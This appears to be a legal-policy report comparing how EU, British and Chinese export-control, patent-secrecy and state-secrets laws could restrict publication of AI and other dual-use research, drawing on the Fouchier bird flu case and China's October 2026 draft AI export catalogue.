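Secrecy affects defenders differently depending on what they need to know. A bank can replace RSA without learning how the attack works, so the NSA's short advice may be enough. The maker of a medical device that can't easily accept new encryption needs to know what resources the attack requires and whether longer keys would help. Vague warnings also let rumours spread. Stories that Anthropic had broken RSA circulated online that week, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell sharply.

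Stopping the research may do the most harm to the post-quantum methods meant to replace RSA. These methods have had far less use than RSA, and people trust them because experts keep trying to break them and failing. The government is urging the whole economy to adopt them quickly, but the AI systems best able to find a flaw in them belong to the companies it has reportedly asked to stop looking. There is a good case for keeping a working attack secret until the main systems have switched to new methods. That case does not justify a general halt, which could leave a flaw in the new standards for someone else to find first.

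## The Dutch bird flu papers: export licences for science in the EU and UK

In 2012 the Dutch government told Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, that he needed an export licence to send a paper on bird flu to the American journal *Science*. American export rules usually let authors send work they intend to publish abroad without a licence. EU and British rules exempt technology only once it is public, so authors may need a licence for a new paper that contains controlled technology. The European control lists leave out most AI research, but governments could add to them fairly quickly.

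### From an American request to a Dutch licence

Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center altered the H5N1 virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health had commissioned the work, as the Dutch health minister told the lower house of parliament in February 2012. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had done a similar study.

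In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, asked *Science* and *Nature* to print the two papers without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board had no power over the journals. Medical Xpress' *Dutch okays mutant bird flu study's publication* (2012) reports that the board reversed itself in March 2012, after reading revised versions, and supported publication.

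The American debate took the Dutch government by surprise. According to a presentation hosted by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office, the government saw an export licence as the only available tool. On March 7 the health minister, Edith Schippers, told parliament that anyone sending detailed information about the virus outside the EU needed a permit (CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012)). Fouchier at first planned to publish without one. A ministry spokeswoman warned that he could face up to six years in prison and $102,000 in fines, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*.

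He then applied under protest, and Henk Bleker, the state secretary responsible for trade, granted the licence on April 27. In his letter to parliament, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), Bleker gave the American board's favourable advice as one of his reasons. *Science* published the paper in June. If the board had stood by its first recommendation, Bleker might have refused the licence, which would have turned a request the journals were free to ignore into a ban punishable by prison.

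### What the judges in Haarlem made of the exemptions

Fouchier's employer went to court to challenge the principle. The EU regulation then in force, number 428/2009, required a licence to export listed technology, and the list included dangerous flu viruses and related technical data. It exempted two kinds of technology that mattered to Fouchier:

- the results of basic scientific research, meaning work done mainly to learn fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective"
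- information in the public domain, meaning information that someone has already made available without restrictions on its further spread

Erasmus relied on both exceptions. Fouchier said he had wanted to understand how H5N1 passes between mammals, and that his methods for making the mutant strains were well known. On September 20, 2013, the district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, the court held that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal" and so went beyond basic research. The judges thought that exceptions to a rule against the spread of biological weapons should be narrow. They also found that Fouchier had taken steps that were not yet public, even if the individual techniques were familiar.

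Fouchier's reading of "basic research" fits the wording of the definition better than the court's. The definition is based on the work's primary aim, and his team made an airborne virus to find out which changes allow it to spread. European Society for Virology (2015) likewise described the ferret studies as designed to increase basic insights. If making something counts as a practical goal, much of laboratory biology is applied research. The court's reading does fit the purpose of the rule, since a recipe is equally useful to a weapon maker whatever its author hoped to learn, but the definition doesn't mention the usefulness of the result.

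The court's reasoning on the public domain exemption was stronger. The exemption covers information that someone "has" made available, and a paper new enough for *Science* must contain something that nobody has yet made available. The exemption therefore does little for the person who first publishes the work, though it protects people who later repeat it.

In mid-2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the Haarlem court's ruling. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains that Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it, so the appeal judges concluded that the lower court had nothing to decide. The Haarlem ruling has no legal force, and no higher court has said whether it was right. Only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the meaning of the exemptions for every member state, and the case never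 reached it.

### Emails, uploads and the "required" passage

Regulation 2021/821 replaced the old regulation in September 2021 and kept both exemptions. *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), the European Commission's guide for universities and research institutes, takes much the same view of first publication as the Haarlem judges. It warns that an intention to publish does not put technology in the public domain, and that releasing controlled technology or open-source software without a licence could break the law. The guide is not binding, but researchers have little other guidance.

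Under the regulation, emailing software or technology to someone outside the EU is an export, and so is describing technology over the phone to someone there or making it available online to people there. A researcher who posts a paper on a public website therefore exports it to every country. The Commission gives the example of an author who wants to publish controlled technology for signal analysers, a kind of electronic test equipment, in an American journal. A general EU licence covers sending this technology to the United States, but the author can't use that licence because readers in other countries will also see the article. The author has to cut the controlled passage, restrict access to it or apply for an individual licence.

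The control list limits this burden considerably. Outside the nuclear field, it covers only the information "required" to reach a listed level of performance. For example, one entry covers converter chips with a resolution of 16 bits or more that take more than 65 million samples a second. A document that explains how to reach that speed but not that resolution is not controlled. The Commission thinks whole papers will rarely meet such thresholds, though short passages may, and only those passages need a licence.

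For passages that do meet a threshold, the basic research exemption is the main way to avoid needing a licence. The Commission suggests assessing whether research qualifies by its technology readiness level, on a scale from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (a proven working system). Research at levels 1 and 2 generally qualifies, levels 3 and 4 depend on the case, and anything higher does not. Industry funding counts against the exemption, especially if the sponsor may review papers or has exclusive use of the results for a time. Both factors would often count against an AI company, because it funds its own research and usually tests new methods on working models.

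European law is less strict than American law about sharing technology with foreigners who are already in the country. A visiting researcher from India can study controlled technology in a Dutch laboratory without a licence under the EU regulation, although sanctions or national rules may still apply. The export happens when the visitor takes the technology home.

### Chips on the list, models off it

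The AI entries on the EU list concern hardware. Under artificial intelligence, the Commission's guide mentions neural computers and integrated circuits for neural networks. In November 2025 the EU added a "500-series" of its own controls, which includes advanced computing and chipmaking equipment, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*. The newest version of the list took effect on November 20, 2026. AEB's *Check your material master* summarises its additions, which include more integrated circuits and chipmaking equipment but no AI models, weights or training methods.

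Some AI work could still fall under older entries. The list covers tools for generating, controlling or delivering intrusion software, and products for breaking encryption. A company that built an AI agent specifically to produce and deliver intrusion software would have to check whether those entries apply. Like the American entry, the intrusion entry has an exception for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks.

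If the EU copied the January 2025 American control on model weights without its exemption for published weights, a developer in Paris would need a licence to release weights that were not already public. Anyone could still pass on weights that a foreign company had already released.

### The catch-all and the national lists

A government can also require a licence for items that are on no list. Under Article 4 of the regulation, it may do so by telling the exporter that an item is or may be intended for:

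1. weapons of mass destruction or missiles that can carry them
2. a military end use in a country under an arms embargo
3. use as a part in military equipment that someone exported without permission

An exporter who already knows of such a use must report it. The exemptions for basic research and the public domain cover only listed items, so they do not apply here.

The second ground matters most for AI, but its definition of military end use is narrow. It mainly covers building the item into military equipment, or using production or test equipment to develop or make such equipment. Model weights that steer a drone could meet that definition. A training method is harder to fit, because the drone contains the trained model and not the method. It is also doubtful whether the ground applies to exports to China, because the regulation covers only arms embargoes imposed by a formal decision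 of the EU Council, the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe or the UN Security Council, and the EU's embargo on China rests on a 1989 political declaration.

Member states can widen the catch-all so that an exporter needs a licence even if it only has grounds for suspicion. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026) lists fifteen that have done so, along with parts of Belgium. The fifteen include Italy, Sweden and Finland, but not the Netherlands, Germany or France. A researcher in Helsinki who suspects that a foreign partner works on missiles may therefore need a licence when a colleague in Amsterdam would not.

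Article 9 gives national governments a broader power. They may control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. Lester (2026), in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, describes the three lists that the Commission published together in July:

- Finland covers high-performance chips such as GPUs and TPUs, the processors that train most AI models, and related computers and technology.
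- The Netherlands covers equipment for making chips, with the related software and technology.
- Spain covers quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and surveillance systems, among other things.

Other member states may then require licences for the same items. *European Commission publishes compilation of national export control lists*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, explains that the authority tells the exporter when this applies. A Dutch laboratory designing AI processors could therefore need a licence because of a Finnish list. None of the three lists has a reported entry for training methods, but a single government could add one without waiting for the rest of the EU.

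### Section 8 of the British act

British law begins with more explicit protection for researchers. Under section 8 of the *Export Control Act 2002* (2002), the government may not make an export control order that prohibits or regulates:

- communicating information "in the ordinary course of scientific research"
- making information generally available to the public
- communicating information that is already generally available

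The exception is an interference that is "necessary (and no more than is necessary)". The secretary of state decides what is necessary, considering the circumstances when the order is made, the reasons for control and the need to respect the freedom concerned. The section does not require ministers to review the order when circumstances change. If a British order restricted a training method because only one laboratory knew it, the order could stay in force after ten other laboratories had published the method, unless a court or a minister acted.

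Another possible gap is that section 8 limits control orders made under the act, while most of Britain's dual-use list comes from the EU's old Regulation 428/2009, which Britain kept after leaving the EU. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) prints that list separately from a shorter British one. A court might hold that section 8 protects researchers only against the British additions. Northern Ireland follows the current EU regulation directly, so a laboratory in Belfast has to check different rules from one in Cambridge.

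In practice, British academics face much the same licence requirements as Dutch ones. The UK government's *Export controls applying to academic research* says the government does not aim to vet scientific papers, but it tells researchers that they need a licence to send controlled research overseas for peer review or publication. The requirement lapses once the paper is public. Breaches carry a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. The guidance is more lenient than the Commission's in one respect, because it treats a plan to produce only a journal article as a sign of basic research. It also confirms that Britain has no deemed exports. British end-use controls can still apply to basic research, and since 2022 Britain has treated China as an embargoed destination under its military end-use control.

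### Secrecy directions under the Patents Act 1977

Britain also has a patent secrecy law similar to the American one. Under section 22 of the Patents Act 1977, the head of the patent office may issue directions forbidding or restricting publication of an application if its contents match a government description of sensitive technology. The ministry concerned then decides whether publication would harm national security. It must reconsider the question within nine months of the filing date and at least once a year after that. While the directions are in force, the office can examine the application but can't grant the patent. Anyone who breaks them can be imprisoned for up to two years.

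Section 23 stops inventors from avoiding this by filing abroad. A person living in Britain whose application concerns military technology, or could harm national security or public safety if published, must either get permission before filing abroad or file in Britain first and wait six weeks.

### Proportionality in place of a presumption

Dutch and British judges would review a restriction on a paper under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the freedom to impart information "regardless of frontiers". A government may restrict that freedom if the restriction has a clear basis in law, serves a recognised aim such as national security, and is "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights considers a restriction necessary if it meets a pressing social need and is proportionate to that need.

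The court applied this test to prior restraint in *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991). English judges had barred newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoirs, while the government prepared for trial. The European court wrote that the Convention does not forbid prior restraints but that their dangers call for "the most careful scrutiny". It accepted the first year of injunctions by 14 votes to 10, but unanimously rejected their continuation after the book came out in the United States and its contents were no longer secret.

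An American court would probably have lifted the injunctions much sooner, because the presumption against prior restraint puts the government at a disadvantage from the first hearing. Under proportionality, a European government can win with good evidence that falls short of proving direct and immediate harm, particularly if it asks only to remove a few paragraphs or delay publication briefly. A judge can also reject a broad measure if a narrower one would work. In *Hertel v. Switzerland* (1998), Swiss courts had forbidden a scientist to state that food from microwave ovens was dangerous. The European court found that this violated his freedom of expression, although most experts disagreed with him.

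In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights required prior restraints to rest on rules that tightly limit their scope and allow effective judicial review. A Turkish order against one website had blocked a whole hosting service, including a student's academic pages. An export licence with vague criteria and no prompt appeal would be open to a similar objection.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also provides, in Article 13, that scientific research "shall be free of constraint". National officials must respect this right when they apply the EU regulation. Governments may still limit it by law if the limit is proportionate and preserves the essence of the right, so under the Commission's guide academic freedom does not exempt anyone from export controls. Article 13 covers research as well as publication, so a laboratory ordered to stop an experiment could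 invoke it directly, whereas an American laboratory would first have to show that the experiment was a form of speech.

The Dutch constitution has its own ban on requiring permission before someone publishes in print. That ban would be little use against a licence required by the EU regulation, since EU law takes precedence. It might be more effective against an entry that the Dutch government chose to add to its national list.

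### The preprint in Amsterdam and in Cambridge

Suppose the laboratory behind the example preprint is in Amsterdam and its foreign co-author is in Canada. A general training method is not on the EU list or the Dutch one, so the authors may email drafts to Canada and post the paper without a licence. They do not need to show that the work is basic research.

Dutch officials could try to stop the paper under the catch-all by arguing that an army under embargo may read it. That argument should fail, because such an army could read almost any technical paper, and accepting it would turn the catch-all into a general power over publication. The catch-all would be more likely to work against a private exchange with a co-author at a missile institute in Iran.

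The government would do better to add the method to its national list, as the Dutch trade minister did with advanced chipmaking machines in 2023, by ministerial regulation. The laboratory would then need a licence to post the paper and could not rely on the public domain exemption. It probably could not rely on the basic research exemption either, because a company developed the method to build better models. Its lawyers would have to argue that the listing was disproportionate, and their argument would be strong if the Canadian co-author already had a full draft and could post it from Toronto.

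In Cambridge the laboratory could also post the paper freely, and explain the method to the co-author during a visit. To restrict it, ministers would need a new control order that satisfied section 8. An order covering all new training methods would be very hard to justify as necessary. An order covering a single technique might be upheld if test results showed that the technique let small groups attack hospitals' computers, even though an American judge would probably want proof that an attack was imminent. Officials could act without a new order only if the laboratory had applied for a British patent before posting. A secrecy direction could then stop the authors from publishing what the application described.

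## China's draft AI export list of October 2026 and its secrecy laws

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on some of its largest AI models, AI hacking tools and other technologies, while the EU's export list still contains no AI models. Chinese officials can also declare a private laboratory's finding a state secret, a power that American officials have only over nuclear data. Yet Chinese companies release some of the world's best open models for free and publish detailed papers on how they trained them, so the breadth of these powers is a poor guide to how much research the government stops.

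### What the draft would prohibit and restrict

China keeps a catalogue of prohibited technologies, which nobody may export, and restricted technologies, which require an export licence. Companies may export any other technology but must register the contract.

The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published the proposed additions in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The announcement covers 40 technologies, 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The AI entries concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. MOFCOM's spokesperson said the draft would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict exports of the other 26, according to ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

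Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, gave more detail in an October 22 post, which *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) summarises. The table combines that summary with the spokesperson's examples and those in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times.

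| Subject | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Trained on "core data" | Trained on "important data", or above a size or capability threshold |
| Agents | Built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Above a set level of performance |
| Cyber tools | Generating and mutating malicious code | Finding software vulnerabilities |
| Chips | | Designing stacked AI chips and 3D flash memory |

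A model would reach the threshold if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, if it had more than 2 trillion parameters, or if its capability ranked in the global top ten. The American rule of January 2025 used the same figure for training operations. The capability test would require an agreed ranking, and a restricted model's status could change without any change to the model, because it might drop out of the top ten when foreign rivals release better ones.

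### Registration before the list is final

Public comments closed on November 15, but one duty began on the day of the announcement. Until a final catalogue takes effect, companies must register on a ministry website before exporting any listed technology, including in deals they had begun but not completed. The announcement requires registration when:

1. a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent
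2. a company licenses technology in China for use abroad
3. the technology's owner or controller in China becomes a foreign entity
4. the ministry expressly asks for registration

Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The registration form covers the technology's sender, recipient, destination and intended use, and the value of the deal. The announcement does not present registration as a request for permission. But registration gives officials early notice of a deal, and the Foreign Trade Law lets the ministry temporarily restrict a technology outside the catalogue if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves.

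Yuyuan Tantian reported that the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". That wording makes registration sound more like an approval than a notice. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, so registration did not open foreign markets to the company.

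The third trigger covers the sale of a whole company. Earlier in 2026, China ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of the AI startup Manus, as GMT Eight's *China's New Outbound Investment Rules Signal a Harder Line* (2026) reports.

### Deployment abroad and use online

The spokesperson said the test for an export is whether restricted technology moves out of China. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers in Brazil meets the test and would need a licence. If the Chinese company installs the model on its own cloud abroad, where it keeps more control, it could get an automatic licence.

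In the ministry's view, a foreigner who uses the same model through a website, an app or a programming interface receives no restricted technology. The ministry also leaves out lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's order against Anthropic raised the same question about remote use, which no American court decided. China has answered it in its companies' favour. This suits Chinese developers, who have gained ground abroad through lower prices and improving models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would prohibit companies from exporting models trained on core data, and it is unclear whether they could still serve foreigners with such models, because the spokesperson spoke only of restricted ones.

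### The catalogue and the Export Control Law

The catalogue rests on the Foreign Trade Law and a set of regulations on technology trade, which date from 2001. Under those regulations, a company that wants to export a restricted technology goes through these steps:

1. It applies to commerce officials, who review the application with science officials and decide within 30 working days.
2. If they approve, it receives a letter of intent, and only then may it start serious negotiations and sign a contract.
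3. It submits the signed contract, and the officials have another 15 working days to issue the licence.

This procedure suits the sale of a manufacturing process to a known buyer. A research paper has no buyer and no contract.

The catalogue's best-known use involved TikTok. On August 28, 2020, a few weeks after President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the app's American business, China added an entry restricting the export of technology that uses data analysis to recommend content to users. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told the state news agency Xinhua that ByteDance might need a licence and should consider pausing its talks. The new entry gave the government a veto over the sale of a private company's algorithm. Cui also defended the 2026 draft, telling Global Times that updating the catalogue keeps other countries from "cherry-picking" advanced technologies.

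The Export Control Law of 2020 separately covers military items and civilian items with military uses, and is stricter in several ways. It treats giving a controlled item to a foreign person as an export, much as the American deemed export rule does. Officials can control an unlisted item for up to two years at a time. A company refused a licence can ask for an administrative review, but the result is final and cannot be challenged in court. The October draft does not use this law, though the government could move AI technologies under it later.

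### Whether a first publication is an export

The 2001 regulations define a technology export as a transfer abroad through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. Their examples are patent sales, licences, transfers of trade secrets and technical services. Posting a free paper does not obviously fit any of these, but releasing weights fits better because the developer attaches a licence that lets people abroad use them.

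The draft excludes AI technology that has "already" entered the public domain through open-source releases, academic papers or similar means. Read literally, this exclusion does not cover the first release of a technology. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) interprets it the same way, saying that models companies have already open-sourced are outside the rules, while future open-source releases qualify for an automatic licence. If the exclusion covered first releases, they would not need a licence. The spokesperson said companies with automatic licences could export almost as soon as they filed.

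The rules are less clear on the first publication of a paper. The ministry offers automatic licences for open-source releases, Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad, chip manufacturing abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. It does not mention new papers. Either the ministry does not consider publishing a paper an export, or a paper on restricted technology needs the full licence. The first reading is more plausible, because under the second it would be easier to release a working model than to publish a paper describing it.

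The ministry has taken the stricter approach before. In October 2025 it issued controls on rare earth technology under the Export Control Law. The controls exempted basic research and technology already in the public domain, but made it punishable to disclose controlled technology publicly for the first time without a licence. The government suspended them a month later as part of a trade truce with the United States. The main text of the October 2026 announcement contains no similar provision.

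Officials cannot license exports of prohibited technologies. If a Chinese team discovers a new way for AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and publishing it counts as an export, the team cannot legally publish it. Yet once someone else has published the same method, anyone in China may send it abroad. The European exemption for public information has the same gap.

### How a private finding becomes a state secret

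China's State Secrets Law, revised in February 2024, defines a state secret as a matter that concerns national security and interests, that officials have designated through the legal procedure, and that only a limited group may know for a limited time. The matters it covers include science and technology. The law has no equivalent of the ownership requirement that protects the example preprint from American classification.

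China's 2015 rules on scientific and technological secrets list the kinds of harm that justify secrecy, including weakening the country's defences and reducing its international competitiveness in science and technology. The competitiveness criterion could cover almost any commercially valuable advance in AI.

Central and provincial agencies, and the bodies they authorise, can designate secrets at all three levels, for up to 10, 20 or 30 years. City-level agencies can use the lower two. Everyone else who produces something that ought to be secret must protect it at once and ask for a decision:

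- An organisation asks the body above it or, if there is none, the agency responsible for its industry.
- If no agency is responsible, it asks the provincial science and technology department.
- An individual asks the same department, after tests have shown that the result is reliable.

A private AI company can have a duty of secrecy before any official has seen its work. This is close to the American idea of "born secret" information, except that an official still has to confirm the designation. The company may also struggle to know when the duty applies, because the government does not publish all of its detailed lists of what is secret.

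The 2015 rules bar officials from classifying anything that is already public in China or abroad, or anything whose circulation nobody can effectively control.

The 2024 revision also requires organisations to protect data that become secret when combined. Judge Warren used similar reasoning in the *Progressive* case.

In China, leaking a state secret can bring seven years in prison, and giving one to a foreign organisation or person can bring a life sentence. In 2001 the Supreme People's Court instructed judges to convict people who supply foreigners with material that carries no secrecy mark if they knew, or should have known, that it concerned national security and interests.

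In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison for arranging the sale of a database on Chinese oil wells to an American company. Xue's defenders said that officials had declared the database secret only after the sale. The case concerned the state-run oil industry, so it doesn't show how courts would treat an AI company, but few researchers would want to assume that information is safe to share just because it isn't marked secret.

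A laboratory would be unlikely to overturn a designation. China's constitution guarantees the freedom to do scientific research, but it also obliges citizens to keep state secrets, and courts cannot strike down a law as unconstitutional. The secrecy administration decides disputes over whether something is secret.

### Data behind the research

The draft catalogue takes the terms "core data" and "important data" from the Data Security Law of 2021. Core data concern national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihood or major public interests. Important data are one level below core data, and regional and industry authorities draw up lists of them. A company needs a security assessment before sending important data abroad.

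Since March 2024, data from academic cooperation have needed no such assessment if they include no personal information or important data. Companies may assume that data are not important unless an authority has told them, or published a notice, that they are. Most machine learning papers should easily qualify for this exemption, but a paper that releases a dataset of hospital records or detailed maps might not. Under rules from 2018, researchers whose work is publicly funded must also give their data to their own institution before sending them to a foreign journal that requires them.

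Under the draft catalogue, a model trained on important data would receive the same classification as the data, so it would be restricted even if it were far below the size threshold.

### Review before publication

The State Secrets Law requires organisations to check information for secrets before releasing it, and the 2015 rules require people who handle scientific secrets to get clearance before they publish papers, apply for patents or attend academic exchanges. Many universities go further and ask every author to complete a form certifying that the paper contains no secrets, which a supervisor or department then signs. This is probably a formality for most papers. China also introduced ethics rules for AI research in April 2026. According to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, these rules build on a system that makes institutions mainly responsible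 for reviewing their own work.

The best documented case of central control over papers comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020, CNN reported on notices that two Chinese universities had posted online and then removed. They required a paper on the origin of the virus to pass through these stages:

1. the university's academic committee
2. the Ministry of Education's science and technology department
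3. a task force under the State Council

Authors could submit the paper to a journal only after the task force had replied. That December the Associated Press published leaked government documents describing a similar approval system for coronavirus research in general. In January 2020, officials had also closed a Shanghai laboratory for "rectification" the day after its team released the first public genome of the virus.

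The pandemic orders show that the government can quickly require central approval for papers on a sensitive subject, using institutions that already review papers, but they are not evidence that it has done so for AI. They also applied mainly to universities and state laboratories, which answer to ministries. Private companies do not answer to a ministry in the same way, although they need official approval for many other things, including offering a chatbot to the Chinese public.

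The evidence that Chinese AI staff face travel limits comes mostly from anonymous sources. In February 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal confidential information. The next month *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. The government has published no such orders. If the reports are right, the limits affect private conversations more than papers, because a researcher who can't attend a conference can still post a paper online.

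### Open releases despite broad powers

Chinese AI companies publish a great deal. In September 2025, *Nature* printed DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model. The paper explained how the company had taught the model to reason using reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. DeepSeek had already released the model's weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes a wide range of Chinese open-weight models that developers worldwide now build on.

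The draft did not immediately stop Chinese companies from releasing model weights. Six days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that people could download the weights of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.3's predecessor was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). The United States had blocked foreigners from using a newer Mythos model that June, while China let a company give away a model with some of the same skills.

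The government had considered stricter rules. Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. RANE says the limits might have covered open models, and that officials had also talked of making the theft or leak of a company's AI technology a national security offence. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* distinguishes the reported meetings from any actual decision and describes options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The October draft is much closer to light registration. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that some AI controls had changed after the first draft and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns.

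The spokesperson gave two reasons for the AI controls. The first is safety, since malicious code written by AI could damage critical infrastructure and the government wants AI to stay under human control. The second is to encourage open-source development and international cooperation, which is the purpose of the exemptions and automatic licences. The spokesperson also called the revision routine and said it was not directed at any country. The ban on tools for generating malicious code fits the safety aim well. The restrictions on chip design and on any model in the global top ten look more like an effort to protect a technological lead, and Cui defends the catalogue on that ground.

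Openness so far is good evidence that the government does not routinely stop AI papers, but weaker evidence about the most sensitive ones, because outsiders cannot count the papers that a reviewer or manager held back. Automatic licensing also depends on the government continuing to want open releases. Officials who already receive a filing for each release could start refusing some without building a new system.

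### The preprint in Hangzhou

Suppose the laboratory behind the example preprint is a private company in Hangzhou and the foreign co-author lives in Toronto. The draft catalogue's reported thresholds apply to models. If the authors tested their method only on small models trained with ordinary data, the paper probably contains no listed technology, and they may post it without registering. This is less certain if the paper explains how the company built a model in the global top ten, because officials could regard the method as part of that model's technology.

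In that case, emailing drafts to Toronto is riskier than posting the paper. A private email sends the technology abroad before it is public, so the exclusion for public technology does not apply. The company would have to argue that the work is joint research using foreign resources and should get an automatic licence. If it also wanted to release the weights of its top-ten model, it should register first, as DeepSeek and MiniMax reportedly did.

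The secrecy laws give officials more power. If officials hear of the paper before the authors post it, the provincial science department could find that disclosure would reduce China's competitiveness and designate the method a secret. The company's best argument would be that the co-author in Toronto already knows the method, so nobody in China can control its circulation and the 2015 rules forbid the designation. But the officials would judge that argument themselves, and if they rejected it, the authors in Hangzhou could go to prison for posting the paper. The co-author could still post it from Canada, and the Hangzhou authors would then have to explain how a foreigner got it.

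Once the paper is online, officials may no longer designate the method. The authors would still face some risk, because a prosecutor could argue that they should have recognised the method's importance and asked for a decision before publishing. DeepSeek's paper in *Nature* suggests that officials do not usually treat training methods this way.

Chinese officials may not need a formal designation to delay a paper. An official could telephone a company in Hangzhou and ask it to wait. The company would almost certainly agree, because it has no realistic prospect of winning a free speech case and needs the government's approval for its products. An American laboratory that received such a call could refuse and, if the official threatened it, sue.
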